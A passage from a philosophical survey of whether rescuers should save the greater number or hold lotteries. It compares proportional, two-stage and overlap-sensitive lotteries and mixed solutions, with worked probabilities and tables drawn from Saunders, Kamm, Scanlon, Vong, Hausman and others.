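Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, presses the second objection again. He thinks any lottery can be reversed by swapping its winners and losers, and that it seems possible to choose between the two versions only by appealing to the numbers. This would be especially awkward for Timmermann, who wanted to avoid that appeal. Taurek's coin toss is less vulnerable to the objection, since reversing it changes nobody's chances.

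### Saunders's two-stage draw

Saunders replies that the objections rest on opposite assumptions. In the inverse lottery, A gets a 2/3 chance because B's and C's chances of losing are both counted in A's favour, which is also pooling, whereas the first objection assumes that pooling is not allowed. Hirose therefore has a dilemma rather than two separate objections. If pooling is allowed, the rescuer may end up with an inverse lottery, and if it isn't, she is back to tossing a coin.

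Saunders looks for a compromise between them. He keeps Hirose's idea of drawing lots for who will not be saved, but does not let B's loss decide what happens to C. If the rescuer draws B first, she still has to choose between A and C, so she tosses a coin. If she always makes two draws, there are six possible orders, each with a probability of 1/6. Each person is left undrawn in two of them and so has a 1/3 chance of being saved. Saunders thinks even Broome would have to call this fair. It is wasteful, though, because the rescuer always saves only one person.

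He removes the waste in two steps. First, if A loses the first draw, the rescuer can save both B and C, so no conflict remains and a second draw is unnecessary. The possibilities are now as follows.

| First person drawn | Second person drawn | Probability | Left to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no draw needed | 1/3 | B and C |
| B | A | 1/6 | C |
| B | C | 1/6 | A |
| C | A | 1/6 | B |
| C | B | 1/6 | A |

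A still has a 1/3 chance, from the third and fifth rows. B and C have each gone up to 1/2, with 1/3 from the first row and 1/6 from a row in which one of them is left alone. Saunders regards this as perfectly fair, although the chances are unequal. Lowering B's and C's chances to 1/3 would not help A.

A third of the time, the rescuer still saves B without C or C without B. Saunders's second step is to save the companion too, even though the companion lost a draw. The rescuer held the lottery only because she could not save everyone, and Saunders thinks it would be "fetishistic" to leave someone behind because of the result once she can help. If A suddenly teleported to the other island, nobody would leave A there for having lost. After this step, the rescuer saves both B and C with a probability of 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 2/3, and A's chance is still 1/3, as in the proportional lottery. Saunders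 argues that if a more complicated fair procedure leads to these odds, rescuers might as well use the odds directly instead of going through the two stages.

Saunders says that the result happens to be proportional in this case and that his argument does not depend on its always being so. But it is always proportional as long as nobody belongs to more than one group. If the rescuer went on drawing losers until every name had come out, each of the n people would be equally likely to come out last. The conflict ends when everyone still in the hat belongs to the same group, which must be the group of whoever would have come out last, so a group of k people has a k/n chance. In the drug case, David lives only if all five others come out before him, which has a probability of 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. Walden mentions drawing every name and declaring the last one the winner as one of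 several ways to hold a lottery. Saunders's procedure amounts to this, except that the winner's companions are saved too, so it is Timmermann's wheel in another form.

This gives Timmermann a fairly good answer to the inverse lottery. If B wins, the rescuer goes to B's island and then has a duty to save C, but if B loses, the rescuer has no corresponding duty to abandon C. The inverse lottery stops after one draw, as if B's loss had also settled C's fate. One can object to that without mentioning numbers, which suggests Walden was too quick to think that only numbers could decide between a lottery and its reverse.

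Saunders allows two descriptions of the last step, in which the rescuer saves someone who lost the lottery. It may be a small departure from fairness for the sake of a better outcome, or fairness may include satisfying every claim one can once the conflict is over. Timmermann would need the second description, because the first appeals to the greater value of saving two people.

Hirose's first objection is harder to answer. Saunders says that A cannot complain because neither step lowers A's 1/3 chance. But 1/3 is the right starting point only if A was not entitled to 1/2. Starting from 1/3 for everyone, the rescuer can raise all three chances to 1/2, or she can leave A at 1/3 and raise B and C to 2/3. Both options help some people without harming others, so avoiding waste is a reason to choose one of them, but not a reason to prefer the second. Saunders's own objection to equal chances that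 are needlessly low seems, if anything, to favour the coin, which gives everyone 1/2. He can appeal to his earlier argument that every extra person should make a difference to the odds, but if that argument works, it supports the weighted lottery without the two-stage draw.

The second draw is also questionable. After B has lost, the rescuer tosses a coin between A and C, although she already knows that she will save B too if C wins. She is choosing between saving one person and saving two, but she decides exactly as she would if B were not there, which was the complaint against Taurek's coin. Saunders can reply that B had his turn in the first draw and lost. But if losing is a reason to leave B out of the second draw, Saunders needs to explain why it stops mattering once C has won.

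## The case for saving the greater number outright

Kamm and Scanlon both argue that a rescuer should save the larger group without holding a lottery. Their balancing argument begins with A alone on one rock and B alone on another. The two claims are equally strong and cancel out, so the rescuer may toss a coin. If C is also on B's rock, A's claim still cancels B's, but no claim cancels C's, so the rescuer must save B and C. In the drug case, David's claim cancels that of one of the five, and no opposing claim cancels those of the other four.

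The argument relies on C's complaint that a coin toss would ignore her. Kamm thinks counting people equally means letting each person's preference make a difference. In a passage Muñoz quotes, Kamm says a rescuer who would decide in the same way without someone's preference has not counted it.

Scanlon builds the complaint into his contractualism, the moral theory he set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People must object to a principle on their own behalf and may not add their objections together, which makes it hard to explain why five deaths should matter more than one. C's complaint seems to solve this problem, since she makes it for herself alone.

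### Otsuka's criticism

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, argues that C's complaint does not stand alone. C's claim ties with A's if the rescuer ignores B, and B's claim ties with A's if she ignores C. C breaks the tie only because B is there too, so A loses to B's and C's claims taken together. Scanlon cannot accept this, because his theory, as Otsuka notes in a later article, bars any appeal to the combined claims of different people. In a 2004 article that Cohen discusses, Otsuka argues against people who deny that there is a duty to save the greater number, so he is not defending Taurek's conclusion.

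Kamm replied by distinguishing two ways of comparing people in pairs, the Blinker View and the Context-Aware View, as Van Gils (2019) notes in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*. On the Blinker View, a rescuer compares A and C as if B did not exist, and finds a tie. On the Context-Aware View, the rescuer takes into account that B's claim already balances A's. Otsuka could answer that considering B while judging C's claim is just a disguised way of adding the two. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon as saying that, of his whole book, his treatment of aggregation was "the part that seemed to me least satisfactory".

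This dispute matters most to contractualists, since anyone willing to add claims together can justify saving the many that way. A defender of weighted lotteries worries instead about cancelling claims against each other. If A's claim is as strong as B's, neither outweighs the other, but it does not follow that both can be disregarded. After the balancing, the owner of the drug is in effect choosing between saving four people and saving nobody. David still needs the drug as much as he did before, and he can ask why an equal claim on the other side should cancel his.

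### Breaking ties and making them

Muñoz finds the same gap in the balancing argument as in Parfit's inference, because responsiveness, or letting one more person break a tie, does not follow from equality. Kamm's requirement has to be that one more person makes a difference when the sides are level, not that each person always does. Suppose that David is in the north and fifty people are in the south. Kamm would send the rescuers south whether Elise was with David or with the fifty.

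Muñoz asks why equality should require that people be able to break ties, rather than create them. Under a unanimity rule, nobody can break a tie, but anyone can create one by voting against an otherwise unanimous group. Taurek's view gives people the same power. If everyone in danger is on one rock, the rescuer has to go there, but if even one person is on another rock, she may go to either. Muñoz finds responsiveness plausible, but he thinks Taurek can reject it without treating anybody as less than an equal. In *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Tyler Doggett goes further and argues that saving the few is fair by Kamm's and Scanlon's own standards.

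Kamm's other argument, which replaces A's death with B's, has a similar gap because it assumes that if the two deaths are equally bad, one can take the other's place in any comparison. Muñoz suggests that Taurek should instead call them "on a par", meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways, one for A and the other for B. The deaths of B and C would then be worse than B's alone, but not worse than A's. Kamm herself has written that people can be moral equals without being substitutes for one another, which lends this reply some support. Muñoz thinks that Zhang's more elaborate version of the balancing argument doesn't avoid the difficulty either. It does not add up claims, but it assumes that two deaths are a greater loss than one, which Taurek denies.

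Muñoz ends by conjecturing that no convincing argument from neutral premises will settle whether numbers count. But most people are not neutral, and agree with Kamm that an extra person should make some difference. A weighted lottery satisfies them too, even when the sides are unequal in size. With Elise in the north, a proportional lottery would give David a 2/52 chance instead of 1/52. According to Saunders, Scanlon accepts that weighted lotteries let each person make a difference. Scanlon therefore needs another reason for saving the many outright.

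### Reshuffling the deck

Scanlon sees "no reason, at this point, to reshuffle the moral deck" by either a weighted or an unweighted lottery. Saunders finds the remark puzzling at first, but notes that a deck can only be reshuffled if it has already been shuffled. He concludes that Scanlon is assuming that chance has already decided who is in which group.

Suppose David and four other people are on a ship that breaks up in a storm. The other four reach a lifeboat and David is left in the water, though it could just as easily have been any of them. Before the wreck, each person had a four-in-five chance of reaching the boat, so a policy of saving the greater number gave each an 80 per cent chance of rescue. A proportional lottery would have given each a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, and a coin toss 50 per cent. All five would have chosen the policy of saving the greater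 number beforehand. Barnett's argument about the ship and the two islands works in the same way.

Saunders then makes David a fisherman who always goes out alone, while the other four are pleasure trippers who only go to sea together. If both boats get into trouble, the greatest-number rule is certain to save the trippers and gives David no chance. A proportional lottery gives them an 80 per cent chance and him 20. The average chance across all five is still 80 per cent under the rule and 68 per cent under the lottery, but the higher average is no use to David because he was never going to be in the larger group. He can reasonably object that chance did not decide who was in which group.

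Saunders considers a reply on Scanlon's behalf, that a society needs one policy for all its emergencies. David is alone at sea, but he may be in the larger group in a burning building or a queue for scarce medicine, so over his whole life he may do better if rescuers always save the greater number. A general policy could also give people an incentive to use rescue services more efficiently.

Suppose that the larger group always contains a share s of the people in danger, and that David belongs to it in a fraction q of his emergencies. The greatest-number rule saves him with probability q, and a proportional lottery saves him with probability qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). The greatest-number rule gives him the better chance whenever q is more than one half, whatever s is. For example, if the larger group is always four people out of five and David is in it 60 per cent of the time, his chance is 60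 per cent under the greatest-number rule and 56 per cent under the lottery. If he is in it only 40 per cent of the time, his chances are 40 per cent and 44 per cent.

The reply therefore works for anyone who can expect to be in the majority more often than not, but not for someone with a rare disease or a remote home, or for the southerners on Taurek's volcanic island. Saunders admits it would be hard to say exactly which cases involve an earlier shuffle, and that people would argue about it.

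Scanlon's defenders might ask what everyone would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were. Even the fisherman might then turn out to be a tripper. Muñoz reports Kamm's objection that this method would also rule out principles that many of Taurek's critics accept, such as the doctrine of double effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means.

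### The cost in lives

The fisherman has a complaint, but a lottery that satisfied it might cost too many lives. Suppose k people are in one group and a larger number, m, are in the other. Saving the many saves m. A proportional lottery saves m people with probability m/(m + k) and k people with probability k/(m + k), which is (m² + k²)/(m + k) on average. Subtracting this from m gives the average number of lives that the lottery costs:

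k(m − k)/(m + k)

A coin toss costs (m − k)/2.

| Groups | Smaller group's chance in a proportional lottery | Average lives lost by a proportional lottery | Average lives lost by a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 5 | 1 in 6 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 v 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | just under 1 | 499,999.5 |
| 1,000 v 1,001 | 49.98% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 v 2,000 | 1 in 3 | 333 | 500 |

Saunders reports Hirose's complaint that a rescuer who uses a weighted lottery might save one person instead of a million. This is possible, but the average loss, compared with always saving the million, is less than one life. In general, the average loss is less than the number of people in the smaller group. Saunders also points out that the complaint applies to every lottery, and that weighting reduces the danger. He thinks a defender of lotteries who cares about how many lives are saved can let the good of saving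 a million override fairness.

The complaint keeps some force despite these figures. An average loss of one life here means a tiny risk of losing almost a million, and some people would give up more than the average suggests to avoid a catastrophe. The lone person's chance also shrinks as the larger group grows, while the average loss does not. In the drug case, David gets a one-in-six chance at an average loss of two thirds of a life. Against a million people, he would get a chance of about one in a million at an average loss of one life. A defender can say that the draw matters because it counts his claim, however small his chance. But the draw will almost certainly not help him, and on average one more person will die because of it.

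Proportional lotteries sacrifice the most lives on average when the smaller group is itself fairly large. With 1,000 people against 2,000, the rescuer saves 333 fewer people on average than if she saved the larger group outright. For a larger group of a given size, the expected loss is greatest when the smaller group is about 41 per cent as large, and it then equals about 17 per cent of the larger group. A critic would do better to use a case like this than one person against a million.

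Hirose's complaint is much stronger against other weighted lotteries. In *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, Chapman treats saving lives and fairness as two separate values and chooses the odds that achieve an equal proportion of each. In the drug case, the most lives the owner can save is five, and the fairest chance he can give David is one half. If David's chance is p, Chapman sets (p + 5(1 − p))/5 equal to p/0.5. This makes p about 36 per cent, and the lottery achieves about 71 per cent of each value. With one person against m, the formula is p = m/(3m − 1), which never falls below one third. The rescuer would save one person instead of a million about a third of the time, so on average he would save about 333,333 fewer lives than if he always saved the million. Chapman thinks Taurek might approve of how little the extra numbers matter. For anyone else, it is probably a reason to prefer proportional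 odds.

### What a rescuer can say to the loser

A draw may also give the losers a better reason to accept the result. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that this requires both fair odds and that the loser could easily have been the winner. A coin toss meets the second condition because the slightest disturbance would have changed how the coin landed.

Spiekermann contrasts the coin with a lottery from long ago. Two fifty-year-olds need the same indivisible good, and the allocator gives it to whichever had the lower number in the lottery that once assigned them to Dutch universities. The odds were equal, but with a lower number the loser would have studied in another city, made different friends and become quite a different person. Spiekermann therefore thinks it far-fetched to tell him he could easily have won.

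The same test helps separate Saunders's two cases. Rescuers who leave David in the water after the shipwreck can tell him that a different wave would have put him in the lifeboat, but they cannot say this to the fisherman, who would have been among the trippers only if he had lived a different way of life. If Spiekermann is right, an earlier shuffle can replace a lottery only when it was recent enough for the loser to recognize himself in the person who would have won.

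His condition is harder to meet in lotteries with very long odds. Spiekermann discusses only equal chances, and he says that "easily" refers to how readily the outcome could have been reversed, not to its probability. In that sense, someone who loses to a million people might still have won easily, since the rescuer only had to draw a different ticket. But Spiekermann also requires that a win for that same person was "reasonably likely". A one-in-six chance may meet this requirement, but a one-in-a-million chance surely does not. A rescuer who holds a draw between one person and a million therefore gives the one almost no chance of rescue, and can't offer much of a reason if that person loses.

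### A lottery only when the numbers are close

Some philosophers conclude that a rescuer should toss a coin when the groups are close in size and save the larger one outright when they are not. Gertken calls such views mixed solutions in *Mixed Feelings About Mixed Solutions*. Lang and Lawlor's verdicts on the two huge islands and on Tom in the Pacific fit this pattern. Even Kamm and Scanlon disagree about close numbers. Kamm would toss a coin between 1,000 people and 1,001, but Scanlon told van Gils in conversation that the extra life should decide, as it does when the choice is between saving one person and saving two.

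A mixed view needs a way to decide when two groups are close enough in size for a coin toss. In Hirose's version, which van Gils sets out, passing over a person without a draw is an unfairness as bad as u deaths. Saving the larger group of m people outright saves (m − k)/2 more people on average than a coin toss, but it is unfair to the k people in the smaller group. The rescuer should therefore toss the coin if ku is greater than (m − k)/2. With groups of 1,000 and 1,001, u must be more than 0.0005 for this to hold. With groups of one and two, it must be more than 0.5.

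The cut-off is m = (1 + 2u)k, but Hirose leaves the size of u open. If being passed over is a tenth as bad as dying and the smaller group has 1,000 people, the rescuer tosses a coin until the larger group reaches 1,200. At that point, tossing a coin saves 100 fewer people on average than saving the larger group outright. If being passed over is a hundredth as bad as dying, the cut-off falls to 1,020.

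Peterson (2010), in *Some Versions of the Number Problem Have No Solution*, denies that unfairness to different people adds up, or that one can trade fairness against lives on a single scale. He thinks that in some cases neither tossing a coin nor saving the many is simply right or wrong, and that it is reasonable to let chance decide between them. Van Gils explains that if the obligation to toss a coin has force F₁ and the obligation to save the many has force F₂, the rescuer tosses the coin with probability F₁/(F₁ + F₂) and otherwise saves the larger group.

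This is really a weighted lottery, since the smaller group wins half of the rescuer's coin tosses. If F₂ is twice F₁, David's chance is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, as in a proportional lottery. Peterson needs no cut-off, but Gertken objects that Peterson therefore cannot call a lottery wrong even when the numbers are very far apart. Van Gils asks how Peterson can add F₁ to F₂ if the values behind them have no common scale, which seems a fair question.

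Gertken's own version, as van Gils describes it, counts reasons. Each person gives the rescuer one reason to save them and another not to give them a smaller chance than anyone else. With 1,000 people against 1,001, there are 1,001 reasons for saving the larger group outright and 2,000 against, so the rescuer should toss a coin. With one person against 1,000, there are 1,000 reasons for and two against, so the rescuer should save the 1,000. If all these reasons weigh the same, which is the simplest assumption though not one Gertken has to make, the cut-off comes when one group is twice the size of the other.

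Van Gils objects that the 1,001 have reasons of fairness too, so there are 2,002 reasons for saving them against 2,000 for saving the smaller group, and the larger group always wins. This seems mistaken, because a coin toss also treats the 1,001 fairly, so fairness gives the rescuer no reason to save them outright instead of tossing a coin.

Van Gils's solution measures unfairness by comparing people in pairs. Everyone left behind suffers an unfairness of one half for each person whom the rescuer saves instead. If she saves the 1,001, each of the 1,000 suffers 500.5, and the total is 500,500. If she saves the 1,000, each of the 1,001 suffers 500, and the total is again 500,500. For groups of k and m people, the total is km/2 whichever group she saves. Since fairness favours neither outcome, Van Gils would save the 1,001 outright because of the extra life. He thinks that one could defend the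 coin only by giving too much weight to fair procedures or too little to saving lives. With equal claims, his mixed view therefore never saves fewer people for the sake of fairness. It uses a lottery only when the groups are the same size, so it avoids the problem of the cut-off.

Any real cut-off has awkward effects on either side. If it comes at twice the size, a rescuer tosses a coin between 1,000 people and 1,999, but the arrival of two more people in the larger group reduces the 1,000's chance from even to none. Below the cut-off, new arrivals make no difference. Muñoz compares views like this to a supermajority rule, under which a single convert does not break a tie. If the larger group grew from 1,000 to 1,999, each of the 999 newcomers could complain, as C did, that the rescuer is deciding exactly as she would have without them. At 1,000 against 1,999, tossing a coin also saves an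 average of 499.5 fewer lives than saving the larger group outright, whereas a proportional lottery would save about 333 fewer.

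## Groups that share members

In an overlap case, unlike the cases so far, at least one person belongs to more than one of the groups that a rescuer could save. Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, argues that equal-chance lotteries are sometimes impossible and sometimes implausible in such cases, and that anyone who believes in lotteries must therefore accept weighted ones.

In one of his examples, a rescuer can save only one of four couples drawn from six people: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A is saved if either B or C is, so A's chance is the sum of theirs. If all three had the same chance, that chance would have to equal twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero. The rescuer could therefore give everyone the same chance only by saving nobody.

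Vong thinks it fair to give each couple a 1/4 chance, which gives A and D a 1/2 chance each and the other four people 1/4 each. In *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, Hausman (2022) suggests this is fair because any other lottery would give someone less than a 1/4 chance. B, C, E and F are all in different couples, so their chances add up to one, and if one of them has more than 1/4, another must have less.

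In another of Vong's cases, giving everyone an equal chance means saving far fewer people. A rescuer can save people 1 to 500, people 501 to 1,000, or people 2 to 999. If she tosses a coin between the two groups of 500, everyone has a 1/2 chance of being saved, but 500 people are certain to die. Only two would die if she chose the third group.

### Vong's lottery

Pooling gives no clear answer when people belong to several groups. If A's baseline chance of 1/6 counted in full towards both of A's couples, and D's towards both of D's, each couple would have a 2/6 chance and the four chances would add up to more than one. The rescuer could scale them all down until they added up to one, as Hausman does with Kamm's procedure, or she could split each person's baseline chance evenly among that person's groups. Both methods give each couple a 1/4 chance, but they do badly in the case with 998 people.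 An even split gives the group of 998 a 49.9 per cent chance, so the rescuer is slightly more likely to save 500 people than 998, which Vong finds intolerable.

His own procedure, the exclusive composition-sensitive (EXCS) lottery, divides the baseline chances unevenly. He also proposed it in his doctoral thesis, *What to do when there isn't enough*. The procedure has four steps.

1. Give each of the n people a baseline chance of 1/n.
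2. Divide each person's baseline chance among his or her groups, in proportion to the number of relevant companions in each. A companion is relevant if at least one of the person's groups leaves that companion out.
3. Add up what each group has received, and draw a group with those chances.
4. If the winning group lies wholly inside a larger one, draw again among the groups that contain it.

Hausman words the second step slightly differently, but his calculations follow this rule. The second step ignores companions who are in all of a person's groups, because they will live whichever of those groups wins and so give no reason to favour one over another.

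In the case with 998 people, person 2 belongs to a group of 500 and to the group of 998. Only person 1 is a relevant companion in the group of 500, whereas 499 people are relevant in the larger group. Person 2 therefore gives 499/500 of his baseline chance to the group of 998. When everyone has done the same, that group has a 99.6 per cent chance and each group of 500 has 0.2 per cent. (Hausman gives 96 and 2 per cent, which look like slips.)

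Hausman works through a smaller example. Four people, A, B, C and D, have equal claims, and the possible groups are AB, ABC, CD and BC. B belongs to three of these. A is missing from one of B's groups and C from another, so both are relevant companions of B. B has one relevant companion in AB, two in ABC and one in BC. B therefore divides a baseline chance of 1/4 among these groups in the ratio 1:2:1. The others divide their chances by the same rule.

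| Baseline chance from | A & B | A & B & C | C & D | B & C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/4 | – | – |
| B | 1/16 | 1/8 | – | 1/16 |
| C | – | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| D | – | – | 1/4 | – |
| Total | 1/16 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/8 |

If the rescuer draws A and B, or B and C, under the fourth step she saves A, B and C instead, because she can save all three. The group of A, B and C therefore has a chance of 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/8, or 11/16, the group of C and D has a chance of 5/16, and C is certain to live because C is in both groups.

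### Groups that can never win

Hausman asks what happens if the rescuer deletes the two useless pairs before she starts. A and B now belong only to the group of three, so each gives it their full baseline chance of 1/4. C has two relevant companions in that group and one in the pair C and D, so C divides the same baseline chance between them in the ratio 2:1. The group of three gets 1/4 × (1 + 1 + 2/3), or 2/3, and the pair gets 1/3. D's chance has gone up by two percentage points, although the rescuer's real choice is the same as before.

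Hausman finds this implausible. He argues that the groups matter only because they determine which people the rescuer can save together, so a group she will never save on its own should not affect anyone's fair chance. He contrasts the case with bargaining, where someone can demand more because he could make a deal elsewhere, since A and B aren't threatening to leave as a pair.

The even split and the scaled-down version of Kamm's procedure have the same fault. The repeated form of Timmermann's individualist lottery, which Hausman does not discuss, avoids this fault. The rescuer draws a name, then draws again among the people she can save along with the winner, and continues until no conflict remains. Because she draws people instead of groups, listing the useless pairs makes no difference.

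| Procedure | Chance for A, B and C, all groups listed | Useless pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| EXCS | 11/16 | 2/3 |
| Even split | 2/3 | 5/8 |
| Kamm's, scaled down | 7/9 | 3/5 |
| Repeated individualist | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The right answer is arguably 2/3. C lives whatever happens, so the conflict is between A and B on one side and D on the other, and proportional chances for two against one are 2/3 and 1/3. Hausman similarly says in a footnote that C's baseline chance should be irrelevant. EXCS also gives 2/3 if the rescuer deletes the useless pairs first. Hausman calls this deletion an easy way out, but objects that it doesn't explain why the useless groups made a difference or help anyone choose between the procedures.

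### A thousand people

Vong's main case against the repeated individualist lottery involves 1,000 people. The rescuer can save people 1 to 500, people 501 to 1,000, or any two people. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so she has 499,502 options.

Suppose person 300 wins the first draw of the repeated individualist lottery. The rescuer can save any of the other 999 people with him, so she draws again among them. The second winner is from the same half in 499 cases out of 999, and the rescuer can then save all 500 people in it. She can save only the two winners in the other 500 cases. She therefore has a 49.95 per cent chance of saving 500 people and a slightly higher chance of saving only two. Vong calls the idea that this is fair "deeply implausible".

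EXCS divides each person's baseline chance into 1,498 equal parts, because each person has 499 relevant companions in a group of 500 and one in each of 999 pairs. The group of 500 gets 499 of these parts directly. It gets another 499 through the pairs wholly inside it, because drawing one of those pairs sends the rescuer to the whole group. The remaining 500 parts go to pairs with one member in each group of 500. The two groups of 500 therefore have a combined chance of 998/1,498, or about two thirds.

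All of EXCS's advantage here comes from groups that can never win. If the rescuer deletes the pairs inside each half, every person has 499 parts for the large group and 500 for the crossing pairs, and EXCS gives the same 49.95 per cent as the repeated individualist lottery. If she instead lists every smaller party that she could take from each group of 500, EXCS makes it practically certain that one of the large groups wins. Hausman's objection seems much more serious here than in his own example, where the difference was only two percentage points.

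A coin toss between the two groups of 500 would give each of the 1,000 people waiting a 50 per cent chance of living, compared with about 33 per cent under EXCS and 25 per cent under the repeated individualist lottery. All of them would be better off with the coin toss, which also treats them equally and always saves 500.

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which voters either like or dislike each possible outcome. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) start, as Kamm does, by giving each of n people a 1/n share of the decision. One rule they discuss, Random Priority, puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn narrow down the remaining outcomes, which is equivalent to the repeated individualist lottery. They show that it is less efficient than a rule that gives each person's share to the most widely supported outcome among those the person likes,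 dividing the share equally if there is a tie.

For the 1,000 people, this rule is equivalent to the coin toss, since each person's share goes to their own group of 500. Useless groups cannot affect it, because a group inside a larger one always has less support. In Hausman's example, however, C's share would all go to the group of three, leaving D with a 1/4 chance. If C's claim is irrelevant to that conflict, D should have a 1/3 chance.

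### From pairs to triplets

Tank and colleagues change Vong's case so that the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two. Each person now belongs to 498,501 triplets, each containing two relevant companions, but still to only one group of 500. Most of each person's baseline chance goes to their triplets, and only about a quarter of those triplets lie entirely within the person's own group of 500. EXCS gives the two groups of 500 a combined chance of about 25 per cent, so the rescuer is three times as likely to save three people as 500. If the individualist lottery was deeply implausible because it made saving two people slightly more likely than saving 500, EXCS must be deeply implausible too.

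Vong's criticism relies on the standard that the largest groups should together have a better chance than all the others combined. Tank and colleagues would rather drop this standard. Even when no groups overlap, a lottery that gives equal claims equal impact sometimes cannot meet it, as in their example of one group of 500 people and 500 separate pairs.

A weaker standard would require only that each larger group have a better chance than any single smaller one. EXCS and the individualist lottery both meet this standard in the cases with 1,000 people, where any particular pair or triplet has a tiny chance. Vong explicitly requires something similar, that each of the largest groups have a better chance than any smaller group.

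Tank and colleagues also refute this standard, with a case of six people. The rescuer can save any three of A, B, C and D, or she can save E and F. E and F belong only to the pair, so if each person has an equal impact on the draw, they contribute 1/6 each and the pair has a 1/3 chance. That leaves 2/3 for the four possible trios. The case would be the same if A, B, C and D swapped names, so a lottery that ignores names must give each trio the same chance. Each trio therefore gets 1/6, half the pair's chance.

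The result is less strange when we look at each person's chance of living. A belongs to three of the four trios and so has a 1/2 chance, compared with 1/3 for E. The rescuer is also twice as likely to save three people as two. Each trio has a small chance only because all four share the 2/3 chance of saving three people. Someone who wanted everyone to have an equal chance of living would favour the pair even more. If the pair had a 3/7 chance and each trio 1/7, all six people would have a 3/7 chance of living.

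Hirose and Saunders define a weighted lottery as one that gives larger groups a better chance than smaller ones. In the six-person case, no procedure that ignores names and gives equal claims equal impact fits that definition, and this includes EXCS and the repeated individualist lottery. The scaled-down version of Kamm's procedure does fit it, since it gives each trio a 3/14 chance and the pair 2/14. But it does so by counting A, B, C and D three times each and E and F only once, which is hard to reconcile with treating their claims equally.

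The usual definition therefore works only when nobody belongs to more than one group. A defender of weighted lotteries could try to define them in terms of people instead, so that a lottery is weighted if each person's claim makes it more likely that one of that person's groups wins. This would keep what Saunders found attractive about these lotteries without requiring that every trio have a greater chance than every pair.

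### Measuring how many people a lottery saves

Tank and colleagues conclude that absolute fairness is a matter of degree. They measure it by dividing the expected number of people saved by the largest number that the rescuer could save at once. The score is 1 if she is certain to save that many and 0 if she is certain to save nobody. In the six-person case, an equal-impact lottery saves 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3 people on average, so its score is 8/9.

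Tank and colleagues report scores for both versions of the 1,000-person case. A coin toss between the two groups of 500 would score 1 in each version.

| Options besides the two groups of 500 | Repeated individualist | EXCS |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Any triplet | 0.2538 | 0.2541 |

A graded measure avoids treating small differences as large ones. Suppose 1,500 people are divided into three groups of 500, and any pair of them is also an option. EXCS gives the three large groups a combined chance of 49.9 per cent. It would be odd to call this deeply unfair but 50.1 per cent acceptable.

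Tank and colleagues find that EXCS does better than the individualist lottery on this measure in some cases. It does worse after a small change to their triplet case, although they say that they cannot construct a case in which this happens. Suppose the rescuer can save either group of 500, or any triplet that includes people from both groups. This leaves out only the triplets within a single group, which she would never have saved on their own. EXCS now gives the groups of 500 a combined chance of less than 0.1 per cent and scores about 0.007, while the repeated individualist lottery still scores 0.2538. On average, EXCS would save about three people and the individualist lottery about 127. So deleting useless groups, which seemed to repair EXCS in Hausman's example, can be disastrous in a larger one.

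The measure is not enough on its own to choose a lottery, because saving a largest group always scores 1. It also doesn't reflect who has which chance, so a rescuer who cares about comparative fairness has to judge that separately.

### Hausman's alternative

Hausman thinks these two judgements should stay separate. For him, comparative fairness means respecting individuals and absolute fairness means fulfilling duties to them, and no single formula can determine how much each should count in every context. He thinks the rescuer should work out what is fairest in each respect, then consider what the good is and what else is at stake.

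He suggests finding the comparatively fairest lottery either by making people's chances as equal as possible or by making the worst chance as good as possible. In his four-person example, these methods give slightly different answers. If C's certainty is included, the four people's chances vary least when D's is 5/11 and A and B, who live or die together, have 6/11. Giving A, B and D a 1/2 chance each makes the worst chance as good as possible. Hausman notes that this also makes everyone's chance equal except C's, an exception that arguably doesn't matter. For absolute fairness, the best choice is simply to save A, B and C.

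In the case with the group of 998, Hausman thinks the two kinds of fairness are too far apart for a plausible compromise. If the good is a lifesaving medicine, he would give it to the 998, leaving the other two people with no chance. If it is a seat at a presidential inauguration, equal treatment may matter more than filling another 498 seats, and a coin toss between the two groups of 500 could be right. He mentions COVID-19 vaccines as a possible case in between, where both kinds of fairness should affect the distribution.

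This approach gives a definite answer whenever one option is best in both respects. Each of the four couples has two members, so they are equal in absolute fairness, and maximizing the lowest chance gives each a chance of 1/4. With 1,000 people and any pair, the coin toss between the two groups of 500 is best in both respects, but neither EXCS nor the individualist lottery produces it.

The six-person case is harder. Always saving a trio saves three people but leaves E and F with no chance. Giving everyone a 3/7 chance saves an average of 18/7 people, which is 3/7 of a person fewer. The equal-impact lottery lies between the two, giving E and F a 1/3 chance and saving an average of 1/3 of a person fewer than always saving a trio. Hausman's approach shows what the rescuer would be trading but not which option she should choose, and he would say that no formula should determine that.

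## Chances proportional to the strength of a claim

In the cases so far, all the claims were equally strong. But one patient may need a drug to stay alive while another needs it to keep an arm. Someone who has to choose between them can weight the lottery by the strength of each claim instead of the number of people, so that the patient who would die without the drug gets the bigger chance.

This idea comes mainly from Broome. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires a random choice and argued that a utilitarian approach cannot adequately explain this. In his 1990 paper "Fairness", he proposed that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, illustrates this with two people, Ann and Bryant. If they have equally strong claims to some grain, each should get half. If they both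 need the same donor heart and Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bryant's, a hospital cannot usefully divide the heart, but it can give Ann a two-thirds chance of getting it.

Sharadin expresses this as a formula. When n people have claims of strengths s₁ to sₙ to one indivisible good, the chance of person i is

sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

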